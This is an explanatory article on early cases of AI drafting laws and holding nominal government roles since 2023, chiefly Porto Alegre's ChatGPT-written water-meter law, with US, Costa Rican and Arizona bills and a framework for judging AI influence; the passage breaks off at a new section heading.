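# AI as lawmaker, minister and adviser: the early cases since 2023 and how much influence they show

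## What would count as an AI having influence in government?

AI chatbots entered politics soon after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed a law written by ChatGPT, apparently the country's first, according to The Independent. Albania's government has since given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. Heads of government have said that they consult chatbots, and campaigners have sent regulators comments written with AI's help. These events have little in common beyond the technology, though news coverage tends to group them together. A prime minister can ignore a chatbot's second opinion, whereas an AI-written clause becomes law once a council passes it, even if nobody has read it.

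Power and influence are also different. Power in a government is the legal right to vote on laws, sign orders or spend public money, which a constitution or statute gives to certain people. Influence is whatever changes what those people do. A lobbyist or a relative can have it without holding office, and a spreadsheet with errors in it can have it too. An AI can have influence in this sense without having wishes of its own.

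### Language models, prompts and invented content

Most of the systems in these cases are language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. ChatGPT is a language model with a chat window, where the user types a written request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. This matters in lawmaking because a law needs definitions, dates, exceptions and penalties, and hardly anyone lists them all in a prompt.

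Language models also make up statements and citations and present them as fact, which is usually called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one leading model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper attributes such errors partly to statistics. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that appears once or never in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. Later training should correct this, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. In a draft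 law, the same kind of error could be a reference, in perfect legal form, to a statute that does not exist.

### How a bill becomes law

A bill is a proposed law, and an ordinance is a law that a city council passes. The New York City Council's process is typical. Council members work with the council's legislative staff to write a bill. A committee holds a public hearing, may amend the text, and votes on it. If the committee approves the bill, the full council of 51 members votes. The mayor then has 30 days to sign or veto the bill. If the mayor does neither, it becomes law. The council can override a veto with a two-thirds vote.

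Brazilian towns make laws in much the same way. According to *Cartilha do Vereador* (Machado, 2019), a Brazilian Senate handbook for councillors, a bill starts as an idea, which may come from a councillor, the mayor or ordinary citizens. The council reads and publishes the bill, committees give their opinions, councillors debate and amend it, and a majority vote sends it to the mayor for approval or veto. National legislatures often add a second chamber. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same version of a bill before the president can sign it, according to the federal government's guide *How laws are made*.

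Who writes the first draft makes little difference in any of these procedures. According to *How a Bill Becomes Law in the U.S. Congress* (2019), from the trade association IAEE, anyone may draft a bill for Congress, but only a member may introduce one. Lobbyists and interest groups were supplying ready-made bills long before chatbots could. A text becomes law only after people introduce it, vote on it and sign it.

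### How a regulation comes about

A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency makes under powers that a legislature has given it. No legislature votes on the text beforehand, which is one reason the public gets a formal chance to object. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), by the Office of the Federal Register, describes the American version. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and usually allows 30 to 60 days for written comments from anyone. It then weighs the comments with scientific data, expert opinion and other facts on record, and may issue the rule, change it or drop it. A White House office reviews the more important rules before the proposal and again before the final version.

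An agency may not base its final rule on how many comments support or oppose it. The statute, as quoted by GSA, the federal agency for government services, requires the agency to consider all "relevant matter presented" and address it when it publishes the final rule. A single comment with new data can therefore carry more legal weight than ten thousand copies of a complaint. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from EDGI, a group that follows environmental policy, describes many final rules as incorporating public feedback, but drastic changes between proposal and final rule as rare.

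### Ministers, advisers and spokespeople

A minister heads a part of the government and has the legal power to issue orders, commit public money and direct a ministry. An adviser has none of these powers. The UK Government's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) forbids ministers' political advisers from authorising public spending or exercising any power that comes from statute or the Crown. They may comment on the advice civil servants prepare for a minister, but may not "suppress or supplant" it. A spokesperson only announces and defends what others have decided.

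An office can also be nominal, meaning that its holder has the title without the powers that normally go with it. Diella's is the best-known example. The Albanian Government's list of ministers gives the prime minister responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual" ministry. According to the news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), Albania's Constitutional Court held in October 2026 that using a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, and that responsibility stays with the official who holds the power by law.

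Most of these cases have a legal answer, which is nearly always that people made the decision. That is little help in judging an AI's influence, because an adviser can affect policy without statutory powers, as British special advisers do.

### The four tests of influence

Influence needs its own questions, and four of them cover most of what one would want to know.

| Test | Question | Where the evidence lies |
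|---|---|---|
| Aim | Who decided that the government should act, and to what end? | The prompt, and what the politician had said or promised before |
| Content | Who supplied the wording, the figures and the choices in the text? | The model's output, set beside the final text |
| Check | Who examined the text with the power to refuse it? | Amendments, committee reports, minutes |
| Difference | Would the outcome have differed without the AI? | Earlier drafts, similar decisions elsewhere, accounts of the people involved |

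The third test needs some care, because people can have the right to refuse an AI's proposal without actually examining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements in which people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving an automated system's actions before they take effect. A council that votes on an AI-drafted bill without reading it still formally has humans in the loop. The report also describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

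### A worked example: the parking rule

Suppose that a town councillor wants to stop cars from blocking the street outside a primary school. She asks a chatbot to write an ordinance that bans parking on school streets from 8 to 9 in the morning and from 3 to 4 in the afternoon. The chatbot returns a page and a half in good legal form. Her prompt did not mention a fine, but Article 5 sets one of €200, which doubles for a second offence. She skims the text, likes it and submits it. The committee moves the afternoon ban to 3:30 and does not change Article 5. The council passes the ordinance and the mayor signs it.

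The councillor had picked the problem and the remedy before she started using the chatbot, and its output changed neither.

The AI influenced some parts of the content more than others. It wrote nearly all the words, but most of them carry out her instructions, and a human clerk who did the same would get little credit for shaping policy. But someone also had to choose whether drivers should pay a fine, how much, and whether repeat offenders should pay more, and in this town the chatbot's output settled all three. Article 5 is a proposal that the council's vote turned into law, so it doesn't count as invented content in the sense of a false claim about the world. A fact-checker checking the draft for fake citations would have found nothing wrong with it.

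The committee, the council and the mayor could each have rejected the text. The committee plainly read part of it, because it changed the hours. The vote alone doesn't show whether anyone considered the fine and thought it reasonable or whether it went unnoticed, though minutes might.

The remaining test is how much the AI changed the outcome. Without the chatbot, the councillor would probably have gone to the council's legal staff, and the town would have had its parking ban a few weeks later. The ban might well have included a fine too, since a ban with no penalty is hard to enforce. Perhaps the staff would have copied the €60 fine from the ordinance on bus lanes. On that guess, the AI added €140 to each fine, which matters to the drivers but is far from AI running the council.

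### Why the tests can disagree

Small changes to the story can change one answer without changing the others. If the committee strikes out Article 5, the AI still supplied much of the wording, but its one independent choice never affects the public. If the councillor instead asks the chatbot what she should do for her district this year and adopts its first suggestion, the AI has helped set the aim, even if a staff lawyer then writes every word of the ordinance.

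Or suppose that she has no staff, and has put the ordinance off for two years because she cannot draft one. The chatbot gives her exactly what she would have written if she could, with no added fine. Its contribution to the content is clerical, but the law exists because of it, so its influence is large on the fourth test. Someone who only read the text would not see that influence.

The tests give different results because each applies to a different point in a decision. A label such as "AI-written" or "human-approved" describes only one of those points. Porto Alegre drew news coverage because an AI wrote the text, and Albania because an AI held a title, but neither fact establishes how much the AI changed.

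### Why the fourth test is the hardest

In principle, documents can settle the first three tests. They can show whether a prompt exists and how many changes were made between a draft and the statute. The fourth test requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

The AI's influence should be measured against what the councillor would have written without the chatbot, using staff, templates, other towns' ordinances and perhaps a helpful lobbyist. Comparing the finished text with a blank page would make everything in it look like the AI's work. Safety researchers face a similar problem when they ask how dangerous a new model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "marginal risk" as the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

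"Outcome" can also mean several things: whether a law passes, what it contains, when it arrives, or how it affects people. An AI may bring a law forward by a month and change nothing else. If a whole town council would have backed any sensible parking rule, an AI's draft didn't determine whether the town got one, though it may have determined the fine. An agency that drops a rule after receiving many machine-written objections may have dropped it because of them, because of a lawsuit, or because its board had opposed the rule from the start. A requirement to answer comments in public helps a little, because it leaves a record. If the agency traces a change to an argument found only in an AI-written comment, that would be strong evidence of influence.

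Accounts from the people involved may be unreliable, because a politician might exaggerate what the chatbot did to get attention or play it down to avoid ridicule. Records from before the publicity, such as an earlier draft or a failed attempt at the same law, are better evidence. Often no such records exist, and then the answer to the fourth test is "unknown", which is a weaker finding than "no".

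### The main cases, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduces ION, an AI system, as an honorary adviser.
- **October 2023:** Porto Alegre's council passes an ordinance on water meters; on 29 November, by the South China Morning Post's dating, its sponsor reveals that ChatGPT wrote it.
- **May 2024:** Ukraine's foreign ministry presents Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson.
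- **July 2024:** The businessman Steve Endacott stands for the British Parliament as "AI Steve".
- **April 2025:** The United Arab Emirates announces a plan to use AI in drafting and amending laws.
- **June 2025:** Southern California's air-quality agency votes down limits on gas appliances after thousands of comments arrive through an AI-assisted campaign platform.
- **August 2025:** Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, says that he consults chatbots for a second opinion.
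- **September 2025:** Albania's government presents Diella as a minister.
- **January 2026:** The news organisation ProPublica reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.
- **October 2026:** Albania's Constitutional Court rejects a challenge to the decrees that mention Diella, as *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

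## How did Porto Alegre come to pass a law written by ChatGPT?

Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.3 million people in southern Brazil, gets its water from a municipal department called DMAE, which bills customers by meter. For months, residents complained to Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, that DMAE charged them to replace stolen meters, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, an article based on The Washington Post's reporting. DMAE had some legal ground for this. In Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (2023), a legal opinion for the city council, the attorney Renan Teixeira Sobreiro notes that the customer is normally responsible for a meter and has a duty to look after it, and he cites three rulings from the state's courts.

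Rosário wanted a law to end the charge. He says he asked DMAE for help and never got an answer, according to a To Vima article taken from The Wall Street Journal. In June 2023 he turned to ChatGPT.

### From prompt to bill

The most detailed account of the drafting is an unsigned, undated document on the website of the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council. It reproduces the prompt and shows ChatGPT's articles beside the version the council's staff made from them. Parts of it read as if Rosário's office wrote them, and the office had a reason to tell a good story, but the document also records a blunder that the office could have left out.

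In a one-sentence prompt, Rosário asked for a municipal bill, originating with the council and not the executive, to forbid DMAE from charging a property's owner for replacing a stolen water meter. Specifying the council shows some legal knowledge, because only the mayor may propose certain kinds of law in Porto Alegre, such as those on the pay of city employees. Lawyers and councillors later checked whether this bill could originate with the council.

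Reports disagree about how long the sentence was, but the differences are trivial. The Portuguese text has 49 words, as Rosário told the Associated Press, and 287 characters with spaces. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives 289 characters, which may include a pair of quotation marks. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, among other sources, gives around 250, which looks like a rough estimate or a rounding of the 239 characters without spaces.

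ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-3.5 model, returned a title, eight articles and a justification, the statement of reasons that accompanies a bill. Rosário's office copied all of it unchanged into the council's electronic filing system on 7 June. The office had not noticed that a length limit had cut off the justification mid-sentence. The council's legislative drafting section, which puts bills into proper form, pointed this out. The office asked ChatGPT for a shorter justification and filed that on 21 June. Two days later the drafting section returned a revised bill, saying it had corrected the spelling and brought the text into line with good legislative technique.

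### What the councillor asked for and what ChatGPT added

The table compares the prompt, ChatGPT's draft and the law as the city government published it, *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023).

| Provision | In the prompt? | ChatGPT's draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on charging for a new meter after a theft | Yes | Protects the property's owner | Protects the user of the water service |
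| Who pays instead | Implied | DMAE replaces the meter and pays for it | DMAE bears the full cost of installing and maintaining the new meter |
| Duty to report the theft | No | The owner must tell DMAE immediately | The user must tell DMAE immediately |
| Deadline for replacement | No | 30 days from the report | 30 days from the report |
| Relief from the water bill | No | If DMAE misses the deadline, the owner pays no bills for the time without a meter | If DMAE misses the deadline, it may not charge for periods without metering |
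| Exception for negligence | No | DMAE may charge an owner whose poor security led to the theft | DMAE may charge only on proof that the user negligently failed to take adequate security measures |
| Power to issue further rules | No | DMAE may do so | Removed |
| Start date | No | Day of publication | Day of publication |

The reports about the deadline and the bill relief are right, because neither was in the prompt and both became law. Rosário told The Washington Post that he had never thought of either idea.

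With a bare ban, DMAE could have obeyed the law while leaving a household without a meter for as long as it liked. The deadline rules that out, and the relief gives DMAE a financial reason to meet it. On a literal reading, the penalty also covers more than the days DMAE is late. Suppose that a resident reports a theft on the day it happens. If DMAE installs a new meter 29 days later, the resident owes nothing for the meter but still has to pay for water. If DMAE takes 31 days, the resident owes nothing for the water either, for all 31 days and not only for the last one. Rosário did not specify in the prompt who should lose money if the city was slow.

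The exception for negligence received less news coverage, although it may matter more to residents. Rosário had asked for a ban with no exceptions, but ChatGPT's draft let DMAE go on charging people who had failed to protect their meters. Neither the draft nor the law defines adequate security measures, so it is unclear whether, for example, someone with a meter in an open front yard needs a locked box around it or a fence. DMAE has to decide case by case, and a resident who disagrees can go to court. ChatGPT's article 7 would have let DMAE settle such questions in general rules, but the drafting section cut that article.

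A human drafter might have made some of the same additions. Replacement deadlines are common sense, and anyone who had read the court rulings on customers' duty of care might well have thought of negligence. But Rosário says that at least the deadline and the relief would not have come from him. He is an AI enthusiast and had reason to play up ChatGPT's part, but the prompt is consistent with his account, since it mentions neither idea.

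### Was the text changed on the way?

Rosário's office filed the proposal without making a single change, as the Associated Press reported. The Wall Street Journal was wrong to report that the council voted on the text exactly as ChatGPT had written it. The Brasilians gave a more accurate account, reporting that the drafting team made minimal changes to adapt the wording and did not oppose any of the content.

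Two of the edits changed more than "minimal" suggests. ChatGPT had followed the prompt in protecting the owner of the property, but the drafting section replaced the owner with the user of the service. A tenant who holds the account with DMAE is now protected directly, which neither Rosário nor ChatGPT had provided for. The other edit removed article 7.

The drafting section also turned ChatGPT's articles into a new article 20-A of the 1987 statute that already governed Porto Alegre's water services. ChatGPT had written a free-standing law that did not mention this statute. The omission looks like an example of a weakness that Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School in the United States, had described earlier in 2023, when he wrote that ChatGPT may not always account for the law's nuances and complexities. The Associated Press quoted him in its report on Porto Alegre, but he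 had been writing about ChatGPT in general.

After that, the operative text did not change. It is the same in the bill as introduced (Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar*, 2023), the version the council approved (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final*, 2023) and the law the mayor signed. The people who changed ChatGPT's draft were staff responsible for the form of the text, and they finished before the councillors began considering it.

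### Who examined it

The council's attorney, Sobreiro, reviewed the bill next and found no legal defect in an opinion dated 20 July. Sobreiro reasoned that the city may legislate on its own water supply, that the mayor does not have the sole right to propose laws on the subject, and that a law may move responsibility for stolen meters from the customer to the city. Sobreiro added that the bill would need an absolute majority, which is more than half of all councillors, not just of those present. Such opinions are not binding and cover only legal questions. Sobreiro wrote that only the council members could decide whether the bill was a good idea.

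The Constitution and Justice Committee considered the bill on 22 August. Its opinion, Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023), by the councillor Nádia Gerhard, again deals with whether the council had the power to pass such a law and whether a councillor could propose it. The committee approved the opinion by seven votes to none. Rosário, the committee's vice-president, voted in favour and is the only person present who is known to have been aware that ChatGPT wrote the bill.

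Neither opinion discusses the 30 days, the waived bills or the negligence exception. Reviewing those provisions was the job of the other committees that examined the bill and of the full council. The council approved the bill unanimously in October, according to the Associated Press. The mayor, Sebastião Melo, signed it on 23 November, and it took effect that day.

The unanimous vote is weak evidence that councillors read the bill carefully. Free replacement of stolen meters is easy to support, and a councillor who had studied every clause would have voted the same way as one who had read only the title. An error in the justification hints that some people read it quickly. ChatGPT's second version, as reproduced in the council's document, has a grammatical slip in its last paragraph, roughly "With the this law, we hope". In the bill as introduced, someone had changed "law" to "bill" but left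 the extra word in.

The same text has a more serious problem. According to the justification, charging customers may be unfair because DMAE is responsible for the security of public property. Sobreiro wrote that the customer is normally responsible. ChatGPT's sentence presents roughly what the bill was meant to bring about as the existing position, though one can defend it as an argument about fairness, which is what justifications are for. A councillor relying on the sentence would have misjudged how much the bill changed. Sobreiro did not mention the difference in the opinion.

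### Why Rosário kept quiet

On 29 November, six days after the law took effect, Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it. He told the Associated Press that the proposal would not have come to a vote if he had said so earlier, and that residents should not lose a useful law because of who or what drafted it. He also wanted to start a debate about AI in public life.

The debate seems to have shaped the choice of subject. The Wall Street Journal reported that the law was boring on purpose, because Rosário calculated that a bill about water meters would pass easily. This is a little at odds with the account that his constituents' complaints moved him to act, but they can both be true, since the grievance was real and nobody would fight over it. An AI-drafted bill on policing or property tax would have attracted opponents with a reason to go through it line by line, so this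 case is weak evidence of how such a bill would fare.

He also wanted to show that government could do more with fewer people. Public employees' pay and pensions cost Brazil over 13% of its GDP, according to The Wall Street Journal. Rosário's main evidence was that ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to write a draft that would normally have taken his six-person team about three days. ChatGPT had also written the press release, and he said the city no longer needed the 20 or 30 press assistants in his own building.

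The case is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes lawmaking more efficient. The bill took 169 days from filing to signature, so three days saved on the first draft would have been under 2% of the total. It isn't clear that Rosário saved even that much. His office filed an incomplete text on 7 June and didn't have a complete one until 21 June. Much of that fortnight was probably spent waiting, but a staff member who had written the justification would have noticed that it had no ending. Rosário also listed checking the bill's constitutionality among the chores that ChatGPT had made unnecessary, but the attorney and the committee did that work anyway.

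### How the council took it

Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, found out from Rosário's post. He told the Brazilian news site G1 that he thought it strange and that, although no law forbade it, it was a "dangerous precedent". According to Global Voices, his concern was that more complex laws than this one on water meters might follow, with other kinds of impact. Most reports left out this reason.

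Within days he had changed his mind. He told the Associated Press that he had read more about the subject and seen that "unfortunately or fortunately, this is going to be a trend". That prediction doesn't resolve his original worry, because the precedent matters more if AI drafting spreads to more complicated laws.

Others stayed angry. Rosário said that some colleagues first thought he had cheated, like a student who hands in homework written by ChatGPT, and then, once they understood, accused him of lying to them. João Bosco Vaz, a councillor for the Democratic Labour Party, said that Rosário should have talked to the others first and called on the council to revoke the law. A week after the signing, a group of public servants held a lecture about the dangers of AI and did not invite Rosário. The Wall Street Journal described voters as "delighted", but quoted only one, a 21-year-old student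 who preferred artificial intelligence to the intelligence of politicians.

### Did he deceive them?

Rosário defended himself by saying that councillors rarely write bills from scratch. He told the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, in remarks translated by Global Voices, that they commonly find another city's law with the same purpose and copy its wording, and that ChatGPT does the same thing in its own way. He could have added that staff and lobbyists also draft bills for politicians, and that sponsoring a bill is not generally taken as a claim to have written it.

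This is a good answer to the charge that he passed off someone else's words as his own. His defence is also stronger because the councillors had the whole text in front of them. Whether a 30-day deadline is sensible doesn't depend on who thought of it, and any of them could have asked what it would cost DMAE.

But the comparison with copying is weaker than he made it sound. If Porto Alegre borrows an article from another city, a doubtful councillor can call that city and ask how often the deadline is missed and how much the waived bills total. ChatGPT's 30-day deadline had no such record to check. An aide who had picked the number could at least have explained it, but Rosário told The Wall Street Journal, "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!", using the pronoun he prefers for the chatbot. A careless politician can also copy a clause without understanding it, and then the fault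 is the same. But colleagues will probably question a number less if they assume a person chose it for a reason, and in this case that assumption was false.

Secret drafting by lobbyists is an odd precedent to cite in Rosário's defence, because people who object to it will hardly accept it as a standard for everyone else. Rosário's secret was more innocent in one respect, since a lobbyist usually has something to gain from the law, whereas ChatGPT had no stake in Porto Alegre's water bills.

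Rosário's own explanation tells most against him. By his account, he withheld the bill's origin because he was certain that revealing it would have stopped the vote. He thought that would have been a bad reason to reject a useful law, and perhaps it would have been, but the decision was his colleagues' and he kept them from making it. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who had used ChatGPT on a bill of his own and said so, told the Associated Press that he was in favour of the practice "as long as it's clear", a standard Rosário could have met with one line in the bill's justification.

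None of this is a strong reason to revoke the law, which Vaz wanted to do. The councillors knew the bill's contents but not its origin, and once they learned its origin they could judge the contents again. The objection is to how Rosário treated his colleagues, and residents whose meters disappear have the same protection however the law was written. How much it helps them depends on how often DMAE misses the 30-day deadline and how readily it alleges negligence.

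Rosário was still a councillor in September 2024, after the affair. Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Ata da Octogésima Quinta Sessão Ordinária* (2024), the minutes of a sitting on 11 September, lists him among those present.

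## Which other laws and regulations have chatbots helped to write?

Before Rosário revealed in November 2023 how he had drafted his water-meter law, other politicians had used ChatGPT openly, and two had said so in their bills. The best-documented cases are a resolution in the US Congress, a Massachusetts bill and a Costa Rican bill, all from 2023, and an Arizona bill from 2024. Only the Arizona bill became law, and ChatGPT supplied just one definition in it.

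| Case | What the politician wanted | What ChatGPT supplied | Who examined it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu's resolution, US House of Representatives | Support for Congress to focus on AI | The whole text | No recorded committee work | Nothing after referral to a committee |
| Barry Finegold's bill, Massachusetts Senate | Rules for systems like ChatGPT | A draft, after several prompts | Finegold's staff and a legislative committee | Merged into a larger bill, which stalled |
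| Vanessa Castro's bill, Costa Rica | A general law on AI | The whole bill and its statement of reasons | A committee, which asked 24 bodies or groups of bodies for opinions | Rewritten, and still a bill in May 2026 |
| Alexander Kolodin's bill, Arizona | A way to challenge deepfakes in court | The definition of a deepfake | Several lawyers, then both chambers | Law since 2024 |

### Lieu's resolution

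Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced his text on 26 January 2023. His office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the prompt, in which he told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI".

ChatGPT wrote the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), apart from punctuation and the word "Now" in a stock phrase. In it, the House supports Congress focusing on AI because AI could greatly improve people's lives and is advancing fast, and because Congress has a responsibility to keep it safe and ethical and to see that its benefits are widely shared.

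ChatGPT added the idea of sharing the benefits, which was not in the prompt, though few members of Congress would probably oppose it. Lieu had already set the resolution's aim. That same week he had argued in The New York Times that Congress should regulate AI. The resolution only asks Congress to "focus" on AI, a weaker verb that came from his own prompt.

The wording mattered little, because a resolution of this kind records the opinion of one chamber and creates no rights or duties. The House sent Lieu's resolution to the science committee on the day he introduced it, and ProPublica's page of the same title (2023) lists no later action.

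### Finegold's bill

Finegold had filed his bill six days before Lieu, and it would have imposed legal duties on companies. Its official title begins *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2023). He wanted to show both what the technology could do and why it needed rules, according to Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*. He and his staff had to "nudge" ChatGPT with several prompts before it produced a workable draft. The bill does not reproduce those prompts, so it is much harder than in the Porto Alegre case to separate ChatGPT's ideas from Finegold's.

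Any company operating a large generative model would have had to register with the state's attorney general and follow six standards. Finegold said the most important thing was a watermark, a hidden or visible mark showing that AI had produced a text. But the bill let a company skip the watermark if it offered users a way to check whether a text came from its model. A teacher with a suspicious essay would then have to try each company's checker in turn. Because the prompts are missing, we can't tell whether ChatGPT added this alternative and nobody objected or whether, for example, a staff member thought watermarks impractical.

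The last section of the bill attributes any errors to its "human authors", not to the language model. This is partly a joke, but it settles who is responsible for errors, a question Rosário left open when he wondered aloud where ChatGPT had got its 30-day deadline.

A committee held a hearing in July 2023, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill. In December the committee merged it with twelve other bills, most of them about cybersecurity, into *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023). The combined bill went to the Senate's budget committee and had gone no further by the end of 2024.

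Some of Finegold's text seems to have survived the merger. His bill would have required companies to protect the personal data they used in training, to get informed consent before collecting, using or disclosing people's data, and to delete or anonymise data they no longer needed. The merged bill has the same requirements in the same order and in very similar words, except that a new state board would write the detailed rules. The requirements appear again in a bill filed in January 2025 (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), where a legislator would have no particular reason to connect them with ChatGPT.

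This example shows only a little about influence, because consent and deletion are standard ideas in privacy law and a human drafter would very likely have included both. But it does show how wording from an experiment can pass into ordinary bills, where people stop asking where it came from.

### Costa Rica's bill and the constitution

On 30 May 2023 Vanessa Castro and four other members of Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4, to write a bill regulating AI. Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2023) opens with their prompt. They told the model to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser, use technical vocabulary, take account of the constitution of 1949 and ask about anything it was unsure of. They filed the result unaltered, explaining that they wanted to start a discussion and that a committee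 could bring in experts later.

The result looks like a law, with chapters, definitions and a new regulator called ARIA. In places it is plainly a chatbot's answer to a user. Article 4 introduces some aspects of the constitution that "could complement" the proposed legislation. Article 14 lists what the country's telecommunications law might contain, although anyone could have looked up what it does contain. The statement of reasons asks the "Congress of the Republic" to pass the bill, but that is the name of Peru's legislature, not Costa Rica's. It also states, without citing a source, that 85% of AI projects run into obstacles because of bias and unexplained results.

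The errors about the constitution are more serious. ChatGPT's Article 4 cites five articles of the constitution. The table compares these citations with the text in the Tribunal Supremo de Elecciones' *Constitución Política de la República de Costa Rica* (1949) and with the version that the committee approved in September 2024.

| Constitution | ChatGPT's description | What the article provides | Article 4 in the committee's version |
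|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | Human dignity is the supreme value | Costa Rica is a democratic, free, independent, multi-ethnic and pluricultural republic | Keeps ChatGPT's description |
| Article 9 | Everyone has a right to an effective remedy in court | The form of government and the separation of powers | Drops it |
| Article 24 | Privacy | Privacy | Keeps the right, without the citation |
| Article 28 | Freedom to seek, receive and spread information | Nobody may be persecuted for expressing opinions | Keeps freedom of expression, without the citation |
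| Article 33 | Equality before the law | Equality before the law | Keeps the right, without the citation |

Two of the five descriptions are wrong but plausible. Many constitutions protect dignity near the beginning, and Costa Ricans do have a right to seek redress in court, but it is in Article 41. Invented content is usually plausible in this way, so a reader who knows the subject only roughly will miss it. The real Article 9 forbids each branch of government to delegate its own functions. Castro's group hadn't done that, since the assembly would still vote, but an opponent could have argued that it had.

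Johana Obando, another assembly member, opposed the bill and complained that ChatGPT had made up statistics and articles of the constitution, according to Context's *ChatGPT drafts law as Latin America seeks to regulate AI*. Her main objection was that the bill was a "list of good wishes" without much force. She made both points before the bill reached the committee, so its members had a public warning about this kind of error.

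The committee reports in *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2024) that it sought opinions from ministries, universities, regulators and business groups, and it summarises eight replies. The economy ministry found the text too general and imprecise in places. The state-owned Banco Nacional replied that its legal specialists had examined the bill and had no comments. The committee then adopted a substitute text. It made the science ministry the regulator, replaced ChatGPT's unspecified fines with a reference to existing law on damages, and sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the European Union does.

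But the false description of Article 1 survived almost word for word, although reading the first line of the constitution would have exposed the error. It is the only citation of the constitution left in the new Article 4, because the committee removed the accurate ones along with the error about Article 9.

The committee voted without a report from the assembly's own legal office. That report was still missing in mid-2025, according to Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025). The institute's lawyers recommended opposing the bill because they feared that the science ministry, which the committee had chosen as regulator, could interfere in university research.

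The mistake would probably do little harm if the bill passed, because a judge would look up the constitution, and Article 33 does protect human dignity. It is better evidence of how well the bill was checked than of any danger. The bill had been on the full assembly's agenda since October 2024, and the OECD's database of AI policies still listed it as a bill in May 2026. The database entry, *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica* (2026), describes the ARIA regulator, which the committee had removed from the bill more than a year and a half earlier. El Financiero's *Costa Rica destaca por su estrategia para la IA* counts only three AI bills before the assembly and says the country has fallen short on AI legislation.

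Castro told Context that the exercise had taught her group that AI is "just another legislative tool that still needs the human hand". That seems right, though in this case quite a few people had overlooked the first article of the constitution.

### Kolodin's definition

Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona's House of Representatives, used ChatGPT more like a reference book. He was writing a bill about deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to pass as real, and had got stuck on what sort of technical processing makes something a deepfake. He told The Guardian, as quoted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024), that he was "by no means a computer scientist" and decided to ask "the subject matter expert".

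He told the radio station KJZZ that several human lawyers had reviewed the definition. According to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024), MultiState, a company that tracks AI legislation, considers this the first law regulating AI to have been drafted with AI.

The bill passed easily. A House committee amended it and approved it by nine votes to none, according to the summary in the Arizona House of Representatives' *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief*. A Senate committee split five to two, but nobody voted against the bill on the floor of either chamber. As in Porto Alegre, these votes don't show how closely anyone read a particular clause. The lawyers' review is better evidence, because the lawyers were looking at the definition and knew it needed checking.

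The definition of digital impersonation is close to the centre of the law. The Arizona House of Representatives' text of the bill as introduced allows a candidate or any other citizen of the state to go to court over a digital impersonation. One remedy is declaratory relief, a formal ruling on the parties' legal position. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona’s new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed* (2024) objects that such a ruling only decides whether the material counts as a digital impersonation under the statute and does not stop anyone from spreading the fake.

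That criticism concerns the remedy, which Kolodin says ChatGPT did not write. But if a judge in such a case can only decide whether a video fits the definition, the outcome depends on the definition. A definition that named particular AI techniques might leave out a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software.

Even so, ChatGPT probably didn't change much. Kolodin had chosen the problem and was already writing the bill. Without a chatbot, he could have called a computer scientist or borrowed a definition from another state. ChatGPT saved him that trouble and may have made the wording of Arizona's law somewhat different.

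### When governments do the drafting

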